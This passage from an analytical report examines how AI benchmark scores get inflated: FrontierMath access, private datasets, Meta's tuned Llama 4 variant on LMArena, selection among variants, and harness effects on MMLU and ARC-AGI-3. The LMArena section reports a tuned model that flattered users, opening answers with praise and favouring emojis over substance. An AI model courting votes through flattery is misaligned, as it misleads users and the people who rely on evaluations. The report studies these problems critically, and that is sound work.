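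Results from other companies' models can help separate the effect of access from differences in difficulty. Google and Anthropic should not have FrontierMath solutions, so any gap between their models' scores on the visible and held-out problems reflects difficulty and chance. The difference between that gap and an OpenAI model's gap estimates the effect of access. Suppose a Google model solved 20% of the visible Tier 4 problems and 50% of the held-out ones. Its 30-point gap would match GPT-5.4 Pro's, which would suggest that access gave OpenAI no advantage. If the Google model's gap were 45 points, access might have added about 15 points to OpenAI's score on the visible problems. Epoch runs other companies' models on the same problems, so it can make this comparison without writing new ones, although the small number of problems would limit what it could detect.

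The best evidence that a high FrontierMath score can be genuine comes from a later model, GPT-6 Astra. Its launch-day score on Tier 4 corresponds to missing one of the 41 private problems. At least 13 of the 20 held-out problems must have remained after Epoch's corrections. If the score covers all 41 problems, and Epoch has not since given OpenAI the held-out ones, then Astra missed at most one held-out problem and solved at least 12, which access to the other problems can't explain. A score of 50% would have been much less informative.

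### Other ways for answers to leak

Held-out questions don't stay entirely secret once an evaluator uses them. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, which sent the text of every problem, but not the solutions, to OpenAI's servers. A company could in principle collect such questions and have its own staff solve them, although nothing suggests that OpenAI did so. Private questions therefore give the most protection the first time an evaluator tests a company's model on them.

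Part of an answer can also be public even if nobody leaks the question. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, but Epoch AI's preliminary analysis found that it had apparently come across a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch allows models to look up mathematical papers, so this broke no rule, and finding the right paper is a useful skill. But the problem tested less original mathematics than its author had intended. Comparing visible and held-out problems would not reveal this, since both groups may contain such problems.

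Another check is to change a question after the model has solved it. Joel Hass, a mathematician who wrote one of the Tier 4 problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved, proposed a harder version of his problem. The model solved that too, which it could not have done by repeating a memorised answer to the original. This is a single case, but the method can be used without a held-out set if the question's author is willing to write a second version.

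### Public questions and the Artificial Analysis index

The FrontierMath dispute concerned one company's privileged access. Many other benchmarks publish their questions, so any developer can train on them, either deliberately or because text collected from the web contains copies. The usual remedy is to keep more of the questions or answers private, as Artificial Analysis has been doing with its Intelligence Index.

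On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of private datasets in the index to 40%, citing the need to prevent "gaming". The share later rose to 45%, according to an announcement reproduced in the newsletter The Code. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on 27 October and announced that private datasets made up most of the index for the first time. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the share was now 60%.

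Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, did badly in the new version. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 55 points to 46, while GPT-6 Astra's score rose. IT之家 reports that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. This slightly understates the gap, because Moonshot had announced but not yet completed the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The best score among models already available to download was 32.

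Press accounts differ on which model led version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, mostly because the lead kept changing. Rankings on this index therefore need a date as well as a version number. IT之家 put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points. On 28 October, a day after announcing the new version, Artificial Analysis named Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the new leader. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

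IT之家 attributes the drop in the open-weight models' scores to the loss of points that developers had gained by optimising for public question banks. This suspicion is reasonable, because a model that has practised on public questions should score lower when an evaluator replaces them with private ones, while a model that learned the underlying skills should hold up better. The pattern of winners and losers fits that explanation.

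The individual tests fit it much less well. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes, and version 5 moved 40% of the total weight from old tests to new or different ones:

| New in version 5 | Weight | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real software projects | 15% | the projects, but not the tests that grade the changes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific work on a computer | 15% | the tasks |
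| HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | the questions |

FrontierCode 2.0, weighted at 15%, accounts for the whole increase in the private share from 45% to 60%. Another 25% of the total weight went to two tests that developers can download. If practice on public questions were the main reason for the open models' earlier scores, those models should have fallen further behind on FrontierCode 2.0 than on the two public tests.

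But IT之家 found the widest gaps for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the two public tests. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, where Claude Opus 5.5 got 68%, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra got 63%. On FrontierCode 2.0 it scored 25.5%, almost the same as the 25.7% of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and an open-weight model from DeepSeek beat both with 28%. (Claude Opus 5.5 still led that test.)

HLE-Diamond counts for a tenth of the index, so the 31-point difference there accounts for about 3 of the 12 points that separated Kimi K3.1 Pro from Claude Opus 5.5. Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for at most another 4.4 points, since no model scored higher than Astra's 63%. Together the two public tests may explain more than half of the gap, though the tests on which Kimi did better narrowed it. The previous version of the index gave Terminal-Bench-Science no weight, so Astra's lead on that test would also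 help explain why its overall score rose.

The open-weight models' poor results on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond could still come partly from overfitting to earlier public questions. A public test released after a model's training has ended can reveal overfitting as well as a private one, and Terminal-Bench-Science is new. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned and revised set of older questions. If the revision corrected wrong answers, a model that had memorised the old answer key would now lose points on those questions.

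Harder tests are at least as good an explanation, because they can widen a gap without any contamination. Version 5 uses only 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose two models that have never seen the questions both solve all 30 of the dropped problems. Of the remaining 40, one model solves 30 and the other solves 20. On the full set they score 86% and 71%, a gap of about 14 points. On the remaining 40 problems they score 75% and 50%, a gap of 25 points.

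Other evidence suggests a real difference that harder tests could expose. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of about four months since January 2026. The gap averages 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This index uses a different scale from that of Artificial Analysis, so the 8 points are not directly comparable with the 12. Some of the underlying benchmarks are public, so contamination could make the gap look smaller than it is.

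Rule changes also affect scores. Artificial Analysis used to give models only the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, 272 include images, and a model that can't process images must answer these from the text alone. Any open-weight model without image input therefore loses points for a reason unrelated to practice on public questions.

The machine-learning researcher Raschka cautions that Artificial Analysis keeps changing what its index includes. It revised the index again in November 2026, when it improved the grading of CritPt and regraded all models on it. A fall from 55 to 46 between two versions therefore does not measure how much a developer inflated the first score.

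A cleaner test would compare public and private questions within a single benchmark. Artificial Analysis had the material for one in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The first version had 6,000 questions, 600 of them public. When it prepared the second version, Artificial Analysis removed the public questions, but it also filtered out questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so the two versions can't be compared directly. The old version would still serve. If Artificial Analysis chose the 600 public questions at random, the two groups are about equally hard, and for a model that answers 40% correctly the standard error of the difference is

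√(0.4 × 0.6 / 600 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 5,400) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

A gap of a little over 4 points would be significant, whereas on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 it would have to be about 15 points. If Artificial Analysis had a score for each group, it could tell how much of an open-weight model's result came from having seen the questions, at least on this kind of test.

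## Tuned variants and the Llama 4 ranking on LMArena

Visitors to LMArena write their own prompts, and the site names the two competing models only after the vote. This makes memorised answers much less useful than on a public benchmark with a fixed set of questions, but the developer still chooses which model to submit. In April 2025 Meta advertised its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with an LMArena rating that a different version of Maverick had earned.

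### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would penalise models that happened to meet strong opponents. LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that Arena's *FAQ* likens to the Elo ratings of chess players. Each AI model gets a positive strength π, and

probability that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Ratings put these strengths on a logarithmic scale, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength. With R for the rating, the formula becomes

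expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 150 points | 70% |
| 200 points | 76% |

The method can compare two models that have never been matched against each other. If A beats B in 64% of their battles, and B beats C in 64% of theirs, each gap is 100 points. A is then rated 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time. This inference can fail if C is unusually good at the kind of question on which A is weak.

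Voters also respond to presentation, so LMArena offers a ranking with "style control". It adds terms to the calculation to estimate how much features such as length and formatting help an answer win, then removes that advantage from the ratings. LMArena has since found other biases to correct. In 2026 it began turning some one-to-one chats into battles, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat.

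### The version behind the 1417 rating

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, wrote in the launch announcement (reproduced by Willison) that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena. That put it in second place. According to ATL FM News, a chart on the Llama website described the tested model as "optimized for conversationality". Meta had therefore disclosed that the score came from a special version, though many readers would not have realized that developers were getting a different one. Meta had both versions of Maverick at launch, whereas the tested and released versions of o3 were four months apart.

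LMArena soon added the version that developers could download, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). The article's text gives no rating for this version, so its rating gap with the tuned variant can only be estimated roughly. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of LMArena, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two versions of another model and found nine models in the 38 points between them, or one place for roughly every four points. At that density, 30 places would be about 115 points. The top of a ranking is usually less crowded, so the true gap was probably somewhat larger.

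A gap of 100 to 150 points means that the experimental version would win 64% to 70% of its battles against the released one. Voters' preference for it is large, but the released version would still win about a third of the time. The rank of 32nd makes the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder points out that many models had nearly the same score, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

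LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. A reader of the newsletter thezvi noticed that nearly all of them opened by praising the user's question. Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in criticising public votes, describes the model answering "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but not the time. When Surge AI checked 500 LMArena votes, it disagreed with 52% of them.

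Length and formatting seem to explain only a small part of the gap. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. Flattery and a chatty tone may have won votes that style control didn't adjust for, since it handles features that are easy to count. The tuning may also have made some answers more helpful.

LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please voters. The statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, also announced a change to the rules. LMArena bears some of the responsibility, because the model it listed in second place was not the one Meta had released for download. Yet Arena's *Our response*, a later reply to critics, maintains that the site had always published results only for publicly available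 models.

Meta defended the practice as ordinary experimentation. *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a copy of a report by The Verge, quotes spokesperson Ashley Gabriel as saying, "we experiment with all types of custom variants". Al-Dahle denied a rumour that Meta had trained its models on test sets, and he blamed uneven quality on cloud services that had not yet set up Llama 4 properly. Bad hosting can lower a score, but the LMArena gap can be explained without it, since Meta had said that the high rating came from a specially tuned model.

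In 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" and that Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

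LeCun's account isn't neutral, because he was leaving to found his own company and was on bad terms with Meta's AI leadership. He didn't accuse Meta of training on test questions in these remarks, but he spoke of benchmarks in the plural. If Meta swapped models on tests other than LMArena, no single model achieved all the scores in Meta's launch table, and the disclosure about the chat version covered only part of the problem.

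In outside tests, the released Maverick was decent but well short of second best. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of release. Artificial Analysis first gave it 49 points, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind a DeepSeek model with 53. The smaller Llama 4 Scout got 36 points, which rose to 43 once Artificial Analysis accepted answers worded as "The best answer is A".

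The released model did much worse on long texts. The Decoder cites a Fiction.live test of questions about long stories. At 120,000 tokens, Maverick answered 28.1% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6%, although Meta advertised that Maverick could handle a million tokens. Few LMArena voters would have noticed this weakness, because the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters.

### Picking the best of several variants

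A developer can also get a flattering rating without tuning a model for LMArena at all. It can test many variants under code names and publish only the best result. Suppose it submits k variants that voters would like equally well. The winner then owes its lead to luck, like the best of the 20 equally good setups in the FrontierMath example. For normally distributed rating errors with standard error σ,

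expected value of the highest rating = true rating + c_k × σ

where c_k is the average of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

The size of σ depends on the number of votes. In 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, one rating point changes the expected win rate by 0.144 percentage points, so σ is about 11 rating points. Singh and colleagues report 95% intervals of about 21 points to either side for a small model, which is the same precision. With σ at 11 points, selection has this effect:

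| Variants tested | c_k | Expected excess of the best rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points |

Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta on LMArena shortly before the Llama 4 launch. If all 27 had been equally good, chance would have put the top scorer 22 points too high. A 22-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 53%, enough to gain several places in a crowded ranking. But Maverick's fall from second to 32nd probably reflected a gap of more than 100 points, and luck could explain at most about a fifth of that.

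Real variants differ in their true ratings, which increases the advantage gained by selecting the top-rated one. If those true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the best measured rating will on average be c_k × √(τ² + σ²) above the mean variant. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that advantage reflects voters' real preference for the chosen variant, and the rest is luck. With τ at 20 points and 27 variants, the winner would come out about 46 points ahead of the average, and about 35 of those points would remain in a new round of voting.

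Assuming that the released model was about as popular as the average of Meta's 27 variants, selection could produce the whole gap of 100 to 150 points only if the variants' measured ratings had a standard deviation of 50 to 75 points. The two versions that were 38 points apart, both candidates for release, give some idea of the normal spread. A difference of that size is typical when the standard deviation is about 34 points, and choosing the best of 27 would then add 67 points. This estimate comes from a single pair and could easily be off by half, but it suggests that a developer would need unusually varied models to gain 100 points by selection.

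Meta may well have had such a varied set, because some of its variants were presumably attempts to please LMArena's voters in different ways. If so, tuning created the advantage, and Meta learned from the private tests which attempt had worked best.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives an idea of how much tuning can raise a model's win rate. They trained three copies of a small language model for the same number of steps. The share of training examples that came from LMArena was 0% for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. A judge model then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from LMArena users. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of these comparisons. On LMArena's scale, these results would put the first copy 205 points below Llama 3.1 8B and the third level with it.

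On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the first copy scored 66.5% and the third 65.9%. So the training brought a large gain on LMArena-style prompts but none on MMLU. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. That is a good reason not to expect a 200-point gain on the real site. But even if the effect were half as large with human voters, tuning would still be a better explanation for Maverick's gap than luck.

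### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena's reply

Most of the study's lead authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on LMArena, and they disclose this. They and colleagues from several universities and the Allen Institute for AI combined records of two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. To find private variants, they also collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, along with the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. Those answers can be wrong, so the counts of private variants are somewhat uncertain.

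"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google, and found none from academic labs. It found 16 more from Meta in LMArena's separate ranking for image input. The authors consider these counts conservative.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested selection most directly by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap. The difference is only 1.1 times its standard error, and chance would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time. But a developer that can keep the 1069 and discard the 1052 still benefits from this normal noise.

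The two sides disagree most about how many points selection adds. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200. In the 12 May 2025 version of their paper, the section's text gives a gain of about 50 points in the best rating from testing 20 variants, but its summary gives a gain of about 100 from testing 10. By the formula above, the first result implies a standard deviation of 27 points and the second implies 65, so they can't both describe the same simulation.

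Arena complained that the spread in the original plot was arbitrary. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. The formula gives 14 points for that case if all variants are equally good, so Arena's figure is plausible as an estimate of luck. But it is of little use for estimating the gain from choosing among variants that differ in quality, which new votes would not remove.

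Arena regards that second gain as legitimate. It argues that any sizeable boost "has to come from substantial model improvements" and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is right if the reader wants to know what voters prefer. Maverick is a counterexample for anyone who uses the ranking to measure general ability, since the version that voters liked was full of praise and emoticons.

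Both sides are partly right about secrecy. LMSYS (2024), the research group that founded the site, published a policy in March 2024 that already had a section on testing unreleased models, so private testing was not a secret. However, Arena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants. A small lab reading the old rules might not have known it could ask for 27 tests. Arena says it never favoured large labs and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

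The study also argues that the large companies got more data to learn from, estimating that Google's models received 19.2% of all battle data and OpenAI's 20.4%. Past prompts can help a developer prepare for later ones, because 7.3% of December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer that tests more variants also collects more prompts.

Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the study had put it at 8.8%. The dispute is mostly about what counts as open. The May version of the study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with downloadable weights but more restricted licences. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

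"The Leaderboard Illusion" also criticizes LMArena for retiring models without notice. LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models to voters, but its code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old questions. If visitors later ask more coding questions, a retired model that is good at code gets no benefit, and its rating is no longer quite comparable with those of newer models. The paper uses four imaginary models to show that retiring one halfway through can change the order of the rest. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

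The May version addresses some of Arena's other objections. It includes the confidence intervals that Arena said were missing and describes a simulation that generates battles and fits ratings to them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps its main charge. Its abstract for the NeurIPS conference repeats the finding of 27 private variants but attributes them to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

The study's first recommendation was to publish every private result permanently. LMArena initially responded that providers can't report their highest test score, because it publishes only the score of the model they release. Willison found this disappointing, since a company can still run dozens of tests and then release whichever model did best. I think he is right about the incentive, but LMArena's response does point to a real limit on the practice, because a company that has to sell the winning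 variant is worse off if that variant is annoying to use. Meta avoided this problem by releasing a different model.

### The rules in 2026

LMArena's rules now mostly prevent what Meta did. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of 30 April, admits a model to the ranking if people can download it or use it through a public service or API. A developer can also have a model listed early if it publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks of the score. It must then confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, LMArena removes the score until it has tested the released version.

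LMArena still allows developers to test several variants privately, within the limits of its capacity. Each variant gets a code name and usually stays on the platform until it has at least 1,000 votes, but the developer can withdraw it earlier. LMArena shares the result with the developer and publishes it only if that model goes on sale or becomes available for download. The study had suggested a public cap, such as three variants at a time, but the policy has none. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models.

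Since 18 September 2025, when LMArena has first tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the release. It originally planned to require 2,000 new votes, and only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The rule it adopted covers every model first tested anonymously but sets no specific number of votes.

If old votes still count, new votes only gradually reduce the effect of luck on a score. Suppose the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants enters the ranking with 1,000 votes and a score that is 22 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, the score is still about 7 points too high. LMArena could remove the whole excess by ignoring votes from before the release. It did something similar at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its rankings using only votes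 from that month onwards. LMArena gave no reason in its changelog.

The April policy still lets the developer of a public model choose a system prompt, a hidden instruction that the model receives before the user's question. Such a prompt can make answers longer, friendlier or more heavily formatted without changing the model itself. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy with stricter wording in several places, no longer includes that permission.

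## Harness and prompting differences, from Gemini Ultra to GPT-6 Astra

A system prompt is only one part of a harness, and other parts can change a score much more. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same set of games. The two harnesses differed mainly in what they let the model remember, and OpenAI advertised the higher score. Companies chose favourable setups before such long interactive tests existed, and the best-known early case involved a multiple-choice exam.

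### Gemini Ultra's 32 chains of reasoning

When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it said the model was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Google compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0% with the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. But Google had sampled 32 chains of reasoning for each question, while OpenAI had put five worked examples in the prompt and taken one answer.

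Google's technical report on Gemini gives both models' scores under both methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of reasoning | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led Gemini on MMLU by 2.7 points under the simpler method but trailed it by 2.7 points under the 32-chain method. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the standard error of each score is about 0.3 points and chance doesn't explain either lead. Google used a human expert score of 89.8%, which Gemini beat only under the 32-chain method.

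Google used a majority vote with a fallback. If enough of the 32 chains agreed on an answer, that answer counted. Otherwise, Google used the answer the model gave without reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement for each model on a separate set of questions. A plain vote raised Gemini's score only from 84.0% to 85.0%, and the fallback brought it to 90.0%. GPT-4 rose from 84.2% to 87.3% with the plain vote and gained nothing from the fallback. Google applied the same method to both models, but it suited Gemini, which would have scored below GPT-4 with a plain vote.

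### How a harness affects a long task

In a long task, the harness runs a loop. It sends the model a description of the situation, reads the reply, carries out the action specified there and prepares the next request. The only information carried from one request to the next is what the harness or the developer's API passes back to the model.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much harness and prompting differences matter. Each of its environments is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with several levels and no instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, and a model that forgets what it has learned must start again.

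OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness held back GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, by discarding its private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning, it spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

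The harness also has to manage the context, the text a model can take in at once. The official harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A game frame has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 frames fit at one character per cell. A game can run to hundreds of frames. OpenAI instead used compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

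OpenAI concedes that the summary produced by compaction can also leave out details, such as why an earlier fix failed. Its coding product, Codex, now has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search the earlier text.

Tools let a model hand work to ordinary software. A team at Duke University built a harness in which a model can run Python code to search its own history of moves. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that this harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three it gave to the harness builders, so the example suggests that gains carry over to some unseen games and not others.

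Retries matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the model has a 1% chance of ruining the task at each one. It will finish 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of such tasks. If the harness detects every failed step and allows one more try, the chance of failure per step drops to 0.01%, and the model finishes about 99%. This assumes that the failures are independent and that the model can undo them. It can often undo changes to code, but it can rarely undo actions such as sending an email.

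OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode 1.1, a coding benchmark, with a short prompt telling it to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI says that this text resembles part of Astra's prompt in Codex and that it did not optimise the prompt for the test. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored 53.5% and 53.4%. OpenAI gives no score for Astra without the prompt, so the prompt's effect is unknown, but a one-point difference could change the order of the three models.

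Outside evaluators need to know about such settings to measure a model's best performance. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the Codex harness. The guide probably made the test a fairer measure of the model, but it also gave OpenAI some influence over an outside result.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 rewards a player for finishing levels in few actions. For each level,

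level score = ( min(1.15, h / a) )²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, the median number among the people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25%. A model that needs 50 gets 4%, and ARC Prize stops it there, at five times the human count.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 through 5, and the game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed. A model that plays the first four levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

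A model could therefore score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline (1/1.26² is roughly 0.63), or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest. Failed levels probably account for most of the points Astra missed, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* observes that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

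The scoring counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for an hour or run code without using up an action. A harness that helps the model test plans in a simulation of the game can therefore raise the model's efficiency as well as its chance of finishing.

A perfect score is well above an ordinary person's. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

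### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses on its Semi-Private set of 55 games, which it does not publish but must send to the developers' servers during a test. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, the two changes OpenAI had tried with Sol.

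| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

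With 55 games, the standard error of the 62.7% score is at most 6.5 points, so chance can't explain the 37-point gap. The differences among the adapter scores mean much less, since ARC Prize doesn't average over several runs. OpenAI's 99.9% is the highest of six nearly identical results.

The adapter cost less at every effort level, so its higher score did not come from more computing power, unlike o3's best result on ARC-AGI-1. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, since a model that remembers its conclusions does not have to work them out again.

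In the Standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model thinks in its visible reply, which the harness can carry forward, while at low effort it thinks privately and then loses most of that work. The result fits the view that memory was the main obstacle, but ARC Prize doesn't explain it, and with one run per setting some of the difference may be chance.

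All twelve runs cost more than $10,000, the maximum for a single run under ARC Prize's testing policy. Comparisons with earlier models may therefore involve different budgets even when the harness is the same.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The benchmark score barely reflects this efficiency because each game's score is capped at 100%. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, cites the 96% figure in his praise on OpenAI's launch page but doesn't name the harness.

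OpenAI says in the opening paragraph of its announcement that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. In a footnote, it says that it used its own API harness, which changes two settings and does not specifically target the benchmark. Its table puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. TNW admits there that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8%.

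An eightfold increase would have been impressive enough. OpenAI could also have used a more suitable score for Sol, the 38.3% it had published five weeks earlier. That score was for the public games, so it would have needed its own footnote, but readers would have seen that the new settings had already helped Sol.

The comparison with Claude Opus 5 is also imperfect. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation had little time and tested the model only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at its own high setting with the Standard harness, but the two companies' "high" settings may not be equivalent.

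### What Astra did with custom tools

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of the outside teams that had tried to find weaknesses in the benchmark. The harness gave Astra a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could write and run code. Astra wrote different programs for each game, including some to read the board, search for solutions and plan moves. In a maze game with guards, it started with a navigation program, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and then wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

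ARC Prize reports no score for this run, so it gives evidence about Astra's behaviour but doesn't show how many points the tools added. The adapter run had already scored within a fraction of a point of the maximum, so tools could add almost nothing there. They might have helped much more under the Standard harness. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

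A high score with tools on the public games is even weaker evidence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100% on them by a custom harness called Tycho, at a cost of $2,986. ARC Prize released its own harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that such scores prove little.

### The scores OpenAI changed after launch

ARC Prize's two results stayed as published, but OpenAI altered other scores on its launch page. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found changes to five metrics within about three hours:

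| Metric | Model | First version | Later that afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% |
| Internal hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| Coding benchmark | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% |
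| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% |

The changes did not all favour Astra, since the older Sol and both Claude models gained on some tests. OpenAI soon restored the original hallucination rates. It also revised Fable 5.1's mathematics score to 83% and then back to 87.8%. The test has 41 private problems, so those scores correspond to 34 and 36 right answers. The lowest score corresponded to 32, so the ten-point swing came from four problems.

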